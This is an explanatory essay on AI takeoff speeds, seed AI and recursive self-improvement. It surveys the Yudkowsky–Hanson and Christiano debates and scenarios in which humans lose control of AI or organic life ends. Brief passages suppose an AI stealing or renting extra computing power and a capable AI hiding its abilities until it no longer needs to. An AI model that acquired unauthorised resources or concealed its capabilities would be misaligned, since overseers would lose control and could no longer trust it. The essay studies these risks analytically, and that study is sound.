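# Hard and soft AI takeoff, and whether an early self-improving AI would threaten all organic life

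## What are hard takeoff, soft takeoff and a self-improving seed?

An AI takeoff is the transition from AI of roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. A hard takeoff takes hours to months, too fast for governments and other institutions to respond. A soft takeoff takes years or decades, during which people widely use the intermediate systems. Most accounts of a hard takeoff rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI and each improved system is better at making the next improvement. A seed AI is the first system able to do this without human help, either by improving itself or by building its successor.

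The writers who coined and spread these terms never agreed on definitions. Two people who both predict a "slow takeoff" may expect different things, and some of the disagreement about the future is about what the terms mean.

### Good's argument and Vinge's timetable

The underlying argument goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) opens by claiming that human survival depends on the "early construction" of such a machine. Good defined it as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man", in a passage reprinted in flyingpenguin's *Good 1964*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be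 the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument does not establish how fast a takeoff would be. His definition implies that the machine can design better machines than people can, but not that each generation arrives sooner than the last or that the gains stay large. A machine that needs ten years to design a slightly better successor satisfies every premise. Good also started from superintelligence, a machine that already outperforms everyone at everything. A takeoff from human level requires a further premise, that a system about as good as people at designing AI is enough to start the self-improvement loop.

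Vernor Vinge (1993), a computer scientist and science-fiction novelist, wrote in *Technological Singularity* that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He argued by analogy with evolution that progress would then be fast. Natural selection tests designs by letting animals live or die, while humans can try things out in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such mental simulations at much higher speed would outpace humans by a similar margin, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". Vinge thought this might surprise even the researchers, and imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters. He also thought Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequence, which was that such a machine would be no more a human tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge named the physical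 extinction of the human race as one possibility.

Vinge (2005) drew the clearest early contrast between soft and hard takeoff in a talk at the Accelerating Change conference. In a soft takeoff, the transition takes years, and people might argue afterwards about when it began and ended. A hard takeoff takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors; Vinge compared the warning signs to those of an avalanche or an earthquake. He saw many reasons to be hopeful about a soft takeoff but found it very difficult to be optimistic about a hard one, which he thought might be beyond any rational planning. His examples of how a hard takeoff could begin included an innocent experiment, a marketing coup and the climax of an arms race.

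Vinge was more specific three years later in *Signs of the singularity* (2008), an essay for the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. He describes a research group exploring variations on its general theory when one experiment "finally gets things right", and the result transforms the world within hours. Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge’s Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes his two grounds for this scenario: the Slammer worm, malicious software that spread across the internet within minutes in 2003, and the rise of humans among the animals.

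Neither the Slammer worm nor the rise of humans supports a takeoff measured in hours. Slammer copied one small, fixed program onto vulnerable computers that were already running, and the program never improved. It is evidence about how fast a finished superintelligence could spread, not how fast one could develop. The rise of humans was quick only by the standard of biological evolution. It suggests that a more capable kind of mind can change the world much faster than its predecessors did, but concluding that an AI takeoff would take hours requires an argument about the machines themselves.

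### The seed

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the hard-takeoff view, said in his mailing-list message *Re: AI* (1999) that he had invented the term "seed AI" for the starting point of the loop. He described a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite both the code and its own architecture. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, then uses that intelligence to redesign itself again. It continues until it either exhausts the available hardware or becomes intelligent enough to create what he called "rapid infrastructure", meaning nanotechnology.

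Yudkowsky (2001) made the term central to *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a book-length work on how to make such a system benevolent. Its glossary defines a hard takeoff as a mind's transition from prehuman or human-equivalent intelligence to superintelligence over days or hours. A table elsewhere in the work allows "weeks or hours". The table lists assumptions that a safety designer ought to make rather than predictions, much as an engineer designs a bridge for ten times the expected traffic. Yudkowsky also wrote that an ultrarapid takeoff was the most likely scenario as well as the safest one to plan for.

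Yudkowsky pictured a program editing its own code, while Good pictured one machine designing the next. Developers now train large neural networks, whose abilities are stored in billions of learned numbers rather than hand-written code, so a system that runs the research and trains its own replacement fits Good's description better. The wider definition of a seed covers both kinds of machine.

### Drawing the line by the clock

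The obvious way to separate hard from soft is to measure elapsed time. The philosopher Nick Bostrom did so in the 2014 book *Superintelligence* and used three classes. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives them as slow (decades or centuries), moderate (months or years) and fast (minutes to days), and notes that the speed affects which human responses are feasible. The Oxford researchers Cotton-Barratt and Ord used two classes and put months on the fast side. So does LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this debate. A takeoff lasting six months therefore gets a different label from almost everyone:

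| Source | Fast or hard | Slow or soft | A six-month takeoff is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, table of 2001 | weeks or hours | months or years | slow |
| Vinge, talk of 2005 | perhaps under 100 hours | years | neither |
| Bostrom, as in *Superintelligence 6* | minutes to days | decades or centuries | moderate |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | months, weeks or days | years or decades | fast |
| LessWrong | minutes, days or months | years or decades | hard |

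Classifying a takeoff that lasts months as hard makes sense if the concern is whether people could respond in time, because legislatures and treaty negotiators seldom finish anything important in half a year.

Measuring how long a takeoff lasts also requires a start and an end point, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technological change, says the criteria for a takeoff having occurred are generally ambiguous. On Bostrom's curve, a system passes human level, then a "crossover" after which its own work drives most of its further improvement, then the point where it alone matches the whole of human civilisation, and finally reaches strong superintelligence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord start from near-human AI and give two possible end points, which could be years apart: when AI far exceeds people in almost all areas, or when it does almost all economically productive work.

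The researcher Tom Davidson measured a different period, which Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* describes as the time it takes to get from AI that could automate 20% of jobs to AI that could automate 100% of them. "Could" means that the AI is capable enough in principle; actual automation depends on companies adapting it to particular tasks. This period ends at about the point where Bostrom's begins, so a three-year takeoff on Davidson's measure could be followed by a transition to superintelligence that takes a week or thirty years.

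### Drawing it by economic growth

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects a gradual takeoff, proposed a test that doesn't require defining intelligence. His test, which AI Impacts quotes, counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one.

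Even Christiano's slow takeoff would be an upheaval. World output has lately grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years. Doubling it in four years would take growth of 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The takeoff is slow in the sense that powerful AI systems transform the economy before the most powerful ones exist.

*A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* illustrates this with a simple numerical model. It assumes that AI can substitute perfectly for human workers, so total output is human output plus AI output. Human output stays at 100, while AI output triples every year.

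| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 101.2 | – |
| 1 | 3.7 | 103.7 | 2% |
| 2 | 11.1 | 111.1 | 7% |
| 3 | 33.3 | 133.3 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |
| 6 | 900 | 1,000 | 150% |

The first one-year doubling runs from year 4 to year 5. Over the four years before it, total output rises by 98%, just short of doubling. If human output also grows by 1% a year, total output more than doubles over those four years and the takeoff counts as slow. Yet the economy would have grown by 7% in year 2, a rate individual countries have often reached, and two years later machines would be doing half of all the work.

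A deeper problem with measuring takeoff by economic output is that AI's capabilities can improve faster than its impact on the world grows. The slides of *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?* distinguish these two speeds. A company could train a superintelligence and keep it in a data centre for three months with barely any effect on national accounts. The statistics might therefore arrive too late to help determine whether people could still intervene. Christiano's test is better suited to settling afterwards who was right.

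### Drawing it by continuity

The remaining approach is based on the shape of the curve. When Christiano and Yudkowsky debated the subject online in September 2021, the introduction to *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* described the soft view as a continuous increase in investment and capability, without huge jumps, and the hard view as a "phase change".

A continuous takeoff can also be fast. If each year in the table above were a week, AI output would climb from about one-eightieth of human output to nine times human output in six weeks. It would grow smoothly, by roughly 17% a day, yet the takeoff would be hard by elapsed time and fast by Christiano's test. No real economy could expand like that, since factories take time to build, but the same arithmetic applies to the amount of research that a population of AI systems gets done. A smooth curve does give warning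 in principle, but the warning helps only if someone is measuring the right quantity and has time left to act.

These confusions have annoyed people in the field for years. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* says that newcomers hear "slow takeoff" and assume that powerful AI is a long way off, when people using the phrase often mean that it is close. If weak systems are already speeding up the economy and AI research, then at any date the world is further along than it would be if little happened until a sudden breakthrough. The post recommends using "smooth" and "sharp", or "soft" and "hard", instead.

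Self-improvement and speed are also separate questions. AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles, says that a hard takeoff does not require recursive self-improvement. It reports that Yudkowsky now thinks ordinary improvement of AI by humans may produce leaps big enough to cause a hard takeoff before AI begins recursively improving itself. Christiano thinks an intelligence explosion is very likely but still predicts a slow takeoff. "FOOM", a slang word common in this literature, roughly means a hard takeoff.

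### Two meanings of early onset

An "early" start to self-improvement can mean an early date, such as 2027 rather than 2060. I. J. Good used the word this way when he called for the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, which he thought would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. "Early" can also mean early in the development of AI, before any system is broadly human-level. A program that was superb at designing AI could start the loop even if it was hopeless at law, medicine or running a factory.

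The second idea appears in Yudkowsky's 2001 table. He advised safety designers to assume that self-modifying systems could begin an open-ended build-up without any general intelligence, rather than that self-enhancement needs near-human intelligence to take off. LessWrong's *Seed AI* likewise describes a program that probably starts with minimal intelligence and reaches or passes the human level over many rewrites.

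Any combination of the two is possible. A narrow seed could appear in 2050, and a broadly human-level one could appear next year. A start that is early in the calendar leaves less time for safety research and for law. It need not mean a fast takeoff, and *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues that a slow, continuous takeoff is more likely if powerful AI comes soon. The problem with a start that is early in capability is that the seed is crude. Yudkowsky doubted whether, if the system that takes off is stupid enough, any programming or training could give it structures that would last through the transformation. The standard clock starts only at human level, so it would also miss part of such a process. A narrow seed might improve itself for years below that level and then cross the rest of the distance in a month.

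### The chain of claims

The fear that an early self-improving AI would destroy all organic life (every carbon-based living thing, from humans to microbes) combines five claims:

1. Someone can build a seed.
2. Once the loop is running, it speeds up.
3. It speeds up early, in one or both senses.
4. Humans lose control of what follows.
5. All organic life ends.

Any of these claims can be false while the ones before it are true. If, for illustration, each had an 80% chance of being true given that the earlier ones are true, the chance that all of them are true would be about 33%. But later claims can still be true when an earlier one is false. For example, people could lose control of AI during a soft takeoff, or to a system that never improved itself.

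The founding texts already give reasons to doubt several of the links. Vinge wrote in 1993 that if brains turned out to need far more computing power than most experts believed, hardware progress would level off because nobody could automate the design work, and no seed would appear. In a 2005 talk, he described how a seed could exist but improve less than expected. If the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power, then going from 100 units of hardware to 1,000 brings no more improvement than going from 10 to 100 did, so a loop that depends on adding hardware would need ever larger additions for the same gain. The argument could also fail on timing, because a loop might speed up only after people had lived with capable AI for decades and learned to manage it.

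Speed alone does not imply loss of control either. Good's happy ending depended on the machine being docile, which he did not take for granted. Vinge was pessimistic because he thought rules strict enough to work would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, which competition would favour. Yudkowsky expected the first self-modifying AI beyond human level to have potentially almost absolute physical power, but he insisted that having such power did not mean using it against people.

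The step from lost control to the end of organic life is the largest, and these early writers mostly passed over it. When Vinge wrote about extinction, he meant human extinction. Yudkowsky recalled first hearing a story that would end all organic life from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky. In it, a machine told to solve a famous mathematical problem converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware. Humans would die as a by-product, along with every other organism, including the bacteria in the soil and the sea floor. The machine would have to be able to take planets apart to do that, but it could end human control of the world with far less capability.

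## Why did some people expect a hard takeoff, and what did their critics answer?

The fullest public argument over whether a self-improving AI would quickly surpass everyone else took place in late 2008 between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on Overcoming Bias, a blog where both wrote. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, LessWrong's guide to the exchange, also lists a live rematch in June 2011 and a 2013 book of the collected posts.

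Hanson had spent nine years in AI research and expected machines to transform the economy. He thought an economy of machine workers might double every year, or even every month. He objected to the idea of a "local" explosion, in which one AI system and a small team, with resources that are tiny on a global scale, find a big innovation in software architecture and pull away from the rest of the world. Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted this description in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*.

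### Cascades, cycles and insights

Yudkowsky's November 2008 post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* described several ways in which steady effort can produce sudden results. In a cascade, one improvement opens the way to others of a different kind. For example, farming tied people to one place and made trade regular, trade created debts, and people invented writing to keep track of them. Farming also fed cities, where one person could spend a lifetime on a subject that a hundred farmers would think about only now and then. Yudkowsky guessed that human intelligence arose in a similar way. Apes that became better at modelling other apes' minds could model their own, which made language possible, and language brought politics, in which cleverness was an advantage. In his account, intelligence rose suddenly even though natural selection had not sped up.

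Yudkowsky admitted that cascades are easier to recognise afterwards than to foresee. His farming example also fits Hanson's view, since writing came thousands of years after farming and both spread to neighbouring peoples.

A cycle repeats a single transformation, using each output as the next input. Yudkowsky's example was the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms. The pile's behaviour depends on k, the average number of new splits that each split causes. If 1,000 atoms split in the first round, then ten thousand rounds later only two or three split if k is 0.9994, but about 400,000 split if k is 1.0006. Fermi had calculated that k would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers of the pile. The pile ran at a k of 1.0006,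 and the neutron count doubled every two minutes until he shut it down after 28 minutes.

People sometimes confuse this comparison with one about bombs. In 1940 nobody had made an explosive twice as powerful as TNT, and by 1945 the best was 4,500 times as powerful. Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, pointed out that Yudkowsky's analogy concerns a single device that goes from nearly inert to highly reactive after a small change, not that leap in explosive power.

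As one of Yudkowsky's readers objected at the time, Fermi had a theory that told him which layer mattered, and nobody had such a theory for AI. Yudkowsky later accepted that precise calculations were out of reach, but hoped to work out whether k could exceed one at all. The blogger Scott Alexander found another mismatch in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022). Discoveries don't disappear as neutrons do, so any AI that can keep finding improvements is above the threshold in some sense. Takeoff speed then depends on whether each improvement takes more or less time to find than the one before.

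The pile also shows that the gain from each round is separate from how long the round takes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products, and the pile needed them to stay above the threshold. If the same k had come from immediate neutrons alone, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Likewise, an AI that has to wait for a new chip factory before each improvement will take off slowly even if the improvements are large.

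Yudkowsky's third source of sudden change was insight, meaning knowledge that makes a range of problems easier to solve, as calculus did. Unlike cycles, insights don't repeat, because taking Newton's step again would not produce a calculus twice as powerful. But Yudkowsky expected an AI's progress to jump once it understood the theory of AI well enough to improve that theory as well as its own code.

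Hanson doubted that there is any such single key to intelligence. He took the word to mean being good at many mental tasks, which requires many good components. In his years as a researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture beat the others by a huge margin. In 2014 he compared the idea to that of someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal. This person might picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop and waving it at the townspeople until they bow.

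### Recursion

Yudkowsky relied most on the argument from recursion, in which the thing that makes the improvements also improves itself. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year, buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends the interest. The friend's income rises to $100,500 and stays there. It would grow exponentially only if the friend kept reinvesting the interest.

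Much technology that seems recursive gains less from each round of self-improvement. An optimising compiler, for example, is a program that makes other programs run faster, and a programmer can run it on itself. Suppose this makes it 20% faster and it uses the extra speed to find more savings. By Yudkowsky's arithmetic, its total speedup rises to 24%, then 24.8%, and never exceeds 25%.

Yudkowsky proposed a test for telling weak loops from strong ones, which was to give the process a sudden push and see whether it sped up. If Intel's engineers in 2008 had received computers from 2018, he guessed, chips would have improved hardly any faster, because the engineers' computers were not what held them back. But if the engineers were software running on the chips they designed, chips 64 times as fast would make them work 64 times as fast. If one doubling of chip speed took eighteen months, the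 next would take nine. He called this scenario unrealistic and used it only to show what changes when the researchers are part of the loop. Throughout history, people had improved their tools and methods while the basic design of the brain stayed the same.

Hanson replied that economies are full of factors that encourage one another without making growth accelerate, and that the chip example left out things that even the simplest growth models include. Yudkowsky agreed that a process working on itself could stall, and said that most AIs would. He claimed that stalling and exploding were the likely outcomes, and that a smooth rise at a speed people could follow would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a narrow range he called a "keyhole".

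A reader asked how Yudkowsky could rule out a six-month takeoff when he also said that nobody could calculate the trajectory. He answered that these were different problems, just as predicting an asteroid's path differs from estimating how small a target it would have to hit. The reply works if an AI's speed of progress could fall anywhere in an enormous range, of which human speed is a thin slice. But people do the early work on an AI, so its progress starts out at human speed, and the argument doesn't show how long it would stay there. Yudkowsky did suggest that progress could speed up suddenly if a slowly improving AI rented or stole thousands of times more computing power. Its self-improvements could then start to build on each other instead of petering out.

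### One project against the world

Even if the self-improvement loop speeds up, one project need not end up far ahead of the others. Hanson pointed out that past growth came from many innovations that spread across the economy. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes him explaining that the economy's doubling time has stayed fairly steady because individual innovations are usually tiny compared with the world economy. The doubling time has changed sharply only a few times, as with farming and industry. From those cases, he predicted that a change to an AI economy would take roughly a decade.

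A project trying to advance faster than the rest of the world also has a problem with secrecy, because selling its discoveries helps its rivals, while hiding them loses the income it needs to grow. Better software may well help people write still better software, but no project gains a lead if everyone benefits about equally.

Yudkowsky gave his most careful reply in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He argued that countries stay within reach of each other because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing at about 8% a year and Australia's at 3%, because China could import knowledge that others had already produced. But the ancestors of humans kept pulling away from the ancestors of chimpanzees, because useful genes did not pass from one species to the other. If AI systems differed enough in design, one system's improvements to itself might be just as hard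 to transfer to another. The speed of self-improvement also matters, because a project that can go from ordinary to overwhelming in a week will already have beaten a competitor seven days behind.

This argument was conditional, and Yudkowsky made some concessions about its conditions. Programmers who shared their chess programs openly had made faster progress, and Hanson had argued that successful AI designs would become more alike. For these two reasons, Yudkowsky came to think that a takeoff shared among many projects was "not completely unthinkable", though he still expected a local one.

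Hanson did not change his position. *What Are Reasonable AI Fears* (2023) quotes him as giving much less than a 1% chance to a scenario in which one AI races ahead and turns on people. The scenario would require a single large advance that improves abilities across the board and stays secret within one project. He wrote that each of these features is rare and that the combination is rarer still. The scenario also requires the AI's goals to change radically without its owners noticing, so his estimate is not for a hard takeoff alone.

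### The evidence from human brains

Yudkowsky wanted to replace arguments by analogy with a measurable quantity, which he called returns on cognitive reinvestment. An AI can use its intelligence to get more computing power, faster computers or better algorithms, all of which make it more intelligent. The question is how much further improvement each improvement pays for. He described three possibilities:

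- With k below one, there is an "intelligence fizzle". Each gain takes exponentially more thinking than the last, and millions of copies of the mathematician John von Neumann get only slightly more done than one.
- With k just above one, there is an "intelligence combustion". AI research speeds up along with the world economy, and people have some chance to react.
- With k far above one and a short wait between rounds, there is an "intelligence explosion", in which an AI rewrites its software or obtains more computers without having to build new factories.

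Yudkowsky's main evidence for an explosion was the evolution of the human brain. If intelligence became much harder to improve as it increased, each step should have taken evolution far longer than the last. The fossils don't show this slowdown. He put about 3.2 million years between the early ape-like ancestor *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus*, and only about 1.8 million between *Homo erectus* and modern humans.

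Yudkowsky drew a second argument from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19%, and additional thinking were of little value, evolution would favor saving the energy and brains would shrink. Human brains instead grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He inferred that better mental "software" must have made extra brain tissue more valuable. Since evolution achieved this by blind trial and error, he concluded that researchers who became smarter at improving themselves should do far better.

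Culture could instead explain much of the gap between humans and chimpanzees. People pass on what they learn, and a species can acquire that ability only once. Yudkowsky considered this objection at length and replied that humans may have only just begun to share knowledge well, while AI systems could copy entire skills from one to another. He also noted the counterargument that going from no sharing to a little might bring most of the benefit.

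Paul Christiano objected that evolution had not been selecting for scientific ability. Chimpanzees seldom gained from being slightly better at designing technology, so easy improvements went unmade until our ancestors' way of life rewarded them. Alexander compared this to a company that designs brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, sales rise sharply, but only because it had neglected something so basic for so long. AI companies constantly look for ways to make their machines more useful, so they should leave fewer easy improvements unmade.

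Yudkowsky answered that the example still shows what is possible. Evolution shaped human brains for tasks such as chipping stone axes and outwitting rivals, yet the same brains could also build nuclear plants. A fairly small change to an ape had produced an enormous range of abilities. This is good evidence that such changes exist, but much weaker evidence that AI developers will come across one suddenly. Nor can we learn from the fossil record how much research each step beyond human level would take.

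### Effort divided by resistance

Bostrom reduced the question to a formula in *Superintelligence*:

> rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into the system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Doubling optimisation power doubles the speed of improvement if recalcitrance stays the same, but leaves it unchanged if recalcitrance also doubles.

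At first, people supply nearly all the effort. After what Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so effort rises as the system becomes more intelligent. For progress to remain steady, recalcitrance would have to rise just as quickly. Bostrom saw several reasons it might be low around human level. For example, a single missing insight might be holding developers up, and a new system might read the contents of a library as soon as it could understand them. He judged a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, and thought the leading project would probably finish before any rival could catch up.

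The formula helps show where people disagree but does not settle who is right. Recalcitrance has no agreed unit, and anyone who infers it from how fast AI is improving cannot then use it to predict that speed. Hanson accepted that AI might speed up software development, but he objected to the graph that accompanied the argument. It showed humanity's combined ability as a flat line, as though everyone else's tools had stopped improving, while one project climbed past it. He asked why effort inside one project should grow so much faster than effort outside it.

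### A slightly worse version comes first

Christiano took over the gradualist side of the argument with a 2018 essay. He argued mainly that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that already has enormous effects. Likewise, an AI that is mediocre at improving AI will come before one that is great at it. He still expected runaway growth eventually. In his view, AI research is already speeding up a little and will speed up more as machines take over a larger share of the work.

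Economic history gives this some support. AI Impacts applied a general form of Christiano's test to estimates of world output, looking for times when output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. It found such doublings only before 3000 BC, a period for which the estimates are very rough, so even the Industrial Revolution counts as gradual by this test.

Yudkowsky thought this proved little, because technology can advance smoothly while its effects arrive suddenly. Alexander gave the example of an AI whose IQ triples every year. Someone publishes a minor paper about it in the year it goes from 5 to 15, and society is transformed in the year it goes from 66 to 200. Yudkowsky also denied that having 95% of a technology brings even 10% of its impact. He knew of no cryptocurrency that had come out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of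 its transactions. He added that warning signs might never appear in economic statistics, because regulators could keep useful AI off the market for years, or a capable AI might hide its abilities until it no longer needed to.

Christiano and Yudkowsky argued directly in a text chat in September 2021, and spent much of it trying to find out where they disagreed. Christiano described a time when people and AI together would double the speed of AI research, which might double again after six months and again three months later. He expected AI to overtake human researchers when it was roughly as fast as they were, and saw no reason for it to arrive already able to double its abilities in seconds. Yudkowsky did not think anyone knew how to measure the speed of AI progress. He repeated that a loop at 0.999 behaves very differently from one at 1.001, so a mediocre self-improver might precede a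 great one by only a month, or an hour.

Neither side was certain. Christiano gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance. He thought one would be very likely if people refused for a long time to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds.

Several more specific predictions came out of the exchange:

- **The economy.** Christiano expected the takeoff to count as slow by his own test of world output. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near its usual rate until the world ended abruptly.
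- **Investment.** Christiano expected companies to pour hundreds of billions of dollars, and eventually trillions, into AI and the hardware for it. With so much money chasing every improvement, there would be fewer surprises like AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players years ahead of most forecasts. Yudkowsky was mildly sceptical that spending would reach such levels.
- **Programming.** Christiano expected poor coding assistants, then slightly better ones, and a large effect on the speed of programming well before superintelligence. Yudkowsky expected their ability to rise in jumps.
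- **Mathematics.** Christiano gave an 8% chance, and Yudkowsky at least 16%, that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, by 2025. They agreed on this bet some months after the main debate.

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's claim about the economy a 69% chance, about four points lower than before the debate. The median answer in a small survey moved from five to seven, on a scale from one (strongly Christiano) to nine (strongly Yudkowsky).

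### How the arguments have aged

Yudkowsky won the mathematics bet, and his prediction of how fast AI would improve was closer than Christiano's. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025, solving five of the six problems. But the improvement looked much as Christiano would have expected, because a slightly worse system had come first. Google DeepMind's 2024 entry fell one point short of gold.

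Christiano's picture of the industry has held up well. Companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI, and coding assistants improved over many versions from a curiosity into a standard tool. World output is still growing at an ordinary rate. Both men's views allow for that at this stage, so their disagreement about the economy remains unresolved.

The scenario of a small team with a secret architecture now looks less plausible, because today's leading systems come from large companies that train similar kinds of neural network on vast amounts of data. *Robin Hanson asks Why Not Wait On AI Risk* quotes Hanson's observation that recent systems are close to each other in ability and improve gradually, which is closer to the world he described than to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky also underrated computing power. In 2013 he wrote that most of the story in AI had always been about software,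 although his list of possible triggers for an intelligence explosion did include somebody with money applying unprecedented computing power to algorithms that kept improving with scale.

Another of his expectations failed. He had considered predicting the shapes of proteins a milestone toward superintelligence, since an AI that could do it might design molecular machines and use them to build anything. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem for single proteins, but it was a narrow AI, and no molecular factories followed.

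Hanson's forecasts about AI have held up less well than his economic arguments. He expected copies of human brains running on computers to arrive before human-level software, which he thought might be centuries away. He also pictured intelligence as a large collection of separately built components. Instead, one general training method produced systems that can write, program, translate and do mathematics. This supports Yudkowsky's long-held view that a single design could yield many abilities at once.

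Large models have also shown that progress can be both smooth and surprising. In a comment that Alexander reproduced, the writer Gwern noted that OpenAI's GPT models had improved steadily on a standard test of predicting text. Nobody could have used that trend to predict the score at which a model would become useful. Such gradual progress makes next year's score easier to forecast than the date when a model will be able to do an AI researcher's job.

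## How difficult would a self-improving seed be to build?

The difficulty of building a seed depends on what it has to change. Yudkowsky's program would have rewritten its own source code. AI companies are now working towards a different loop, in which trained models write code, run experiments and help train their successors.

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean both automated AI research and an AI's restructuring of itself. *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* calls the first the "easy" version and the second the "hard" one. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, noted that some writers use the term whenever a model's abilities help to make better models, while others reserve it for cases where this feedback is strong.

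### Does the old idea apply to neural networks?

A neural network's abilities lie in its learned numbers, called weights, rather than in the fairly short code that trains it. A model that read its own training code would learn how it was made but very little about how it thinks. Lermen points out in *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly* that current systems have no special insight into their own workings.

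The most obvious way for a model to improve itself is therefore to help train a successor. This works, but a large training run occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, whereas the program Yudkowsky imagined could have tested a rewrite moments after writing it.

A quicker way is to rewrite the harness, the ordinary code that surrounds a model and controls its prompts, memory, tools and search for solutions. A model can read and edit this code much as Yudkowsky imagined, but doing so doesn't change the model itself.

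A model can also edit its own weights directly, which comes closest to the original idea. 虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), an overview on a Chinese business-news site, describes an experiment, Self-Rewriting, in which a 27-billion-weight model did this. Its accuracy on new mathematics problems rose by 6.6 percentage points, and it kept improving for eight rounds. It also repaired a damaged copy of itself, raising the copy's score on an image test from 7% to 70%. Smaller models gained nothing or damaged themselves.

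The old idea applies to neural networks, though only on a small scale so far. The fastest takeoff scenarios, lasting hours, assumed that rewriting would take almost no time. If each round of improvement requires a new training run, the loop can still work, but it can't finish within hours.

### Evolution managed it

Yudkowsky's argument from evolution also applies to building a seed. If blind trial and error could get from worms to physicists, deliberate design should be able to do it in far less time.

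The genome also limits how long the recipe for a human brain can be. Its three billion letters, at two bits each, come to about 750 megabytes, and that covers the whole body. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, quotes Alan Turing's hope from 1950 that a child's brain contains "so little mechanism" that people could easily program something like it and then educate it. Modern AI is somewhat similar, in that a short program is trained on an enormous amount of data.

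In *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined a serious objection to the evolutionary argument. Everyone who wonders how likely intelligent life is to evolve lives on a planet where it did, whether it arises on one suitable planet in ten or one in a billion billion. We therefore can't tell from evolution's success on Earth alone whether that success was likely or a freak accident that engineers have no reason to expect to repeat.

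Shulman and Bostrom then looked for evidence that avoids this selection effect. Octopuses and crows are good at solving problems, and their lineages split from ours long before any common ancestor was clever. Humans could have existed without clever octopuses, so octopus intelligence is some evidence that much of the evolution of human intelligence wasn't extremely difficult. It is weaker evidence about the last step, from clever animals to scientists, which only one lineage has completed. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that a probabilistic version of the evolutionary argument still largely holds.

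That still leaves open how difficult a seed would be to build. Evolution acted on an immense number of animals over hundreds of millions of years, so building a seed could be possible but take a century of effort.

Bostrom suggests, more optimistically, that developers might lack only a single insight. If a self-improvement loop needs ten abilities, it won't run with nine, but adding the tenth starts it. By May 2026, Claude had written 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to a figure cited in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). The missing ability might be as specific as judging which experiments are worth running. But it is hard to tell from outside whether a loop lacks one ability or thirty.

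### Limits from logic and mathematics

Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, applied the term "recursive self-improvement" strictly. He counted a program that invents a faster kind of memory, but not one that buys more memory. In 2015 he knew of no working example.

Part of the difficulty is mathematical. In 1953 the logician Henry Rice proved that no program can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program behaves in a given way. A seed therefore can't have a perfect, general test for whether a rewrite is an improvement. It also can't try every possible program, since the number of programs just 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text) has 302 digits.

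A self-improving AI could be useful despite these results, which rule out only a perfect one. The same theorems apply to human programmers, who still improve software because they consider only changes they can understand and accept evidence short of certainty. A seed could do the same, at the risk of making mistakes.

A seed that required certainty would also have to prove that a successor reasoning by the same rules would never prove anything false. But Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. The seed could therefore approve only successors that reason by weaker rules, and the rules would get weaker with each generation. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle, after the logician Martin Löb.

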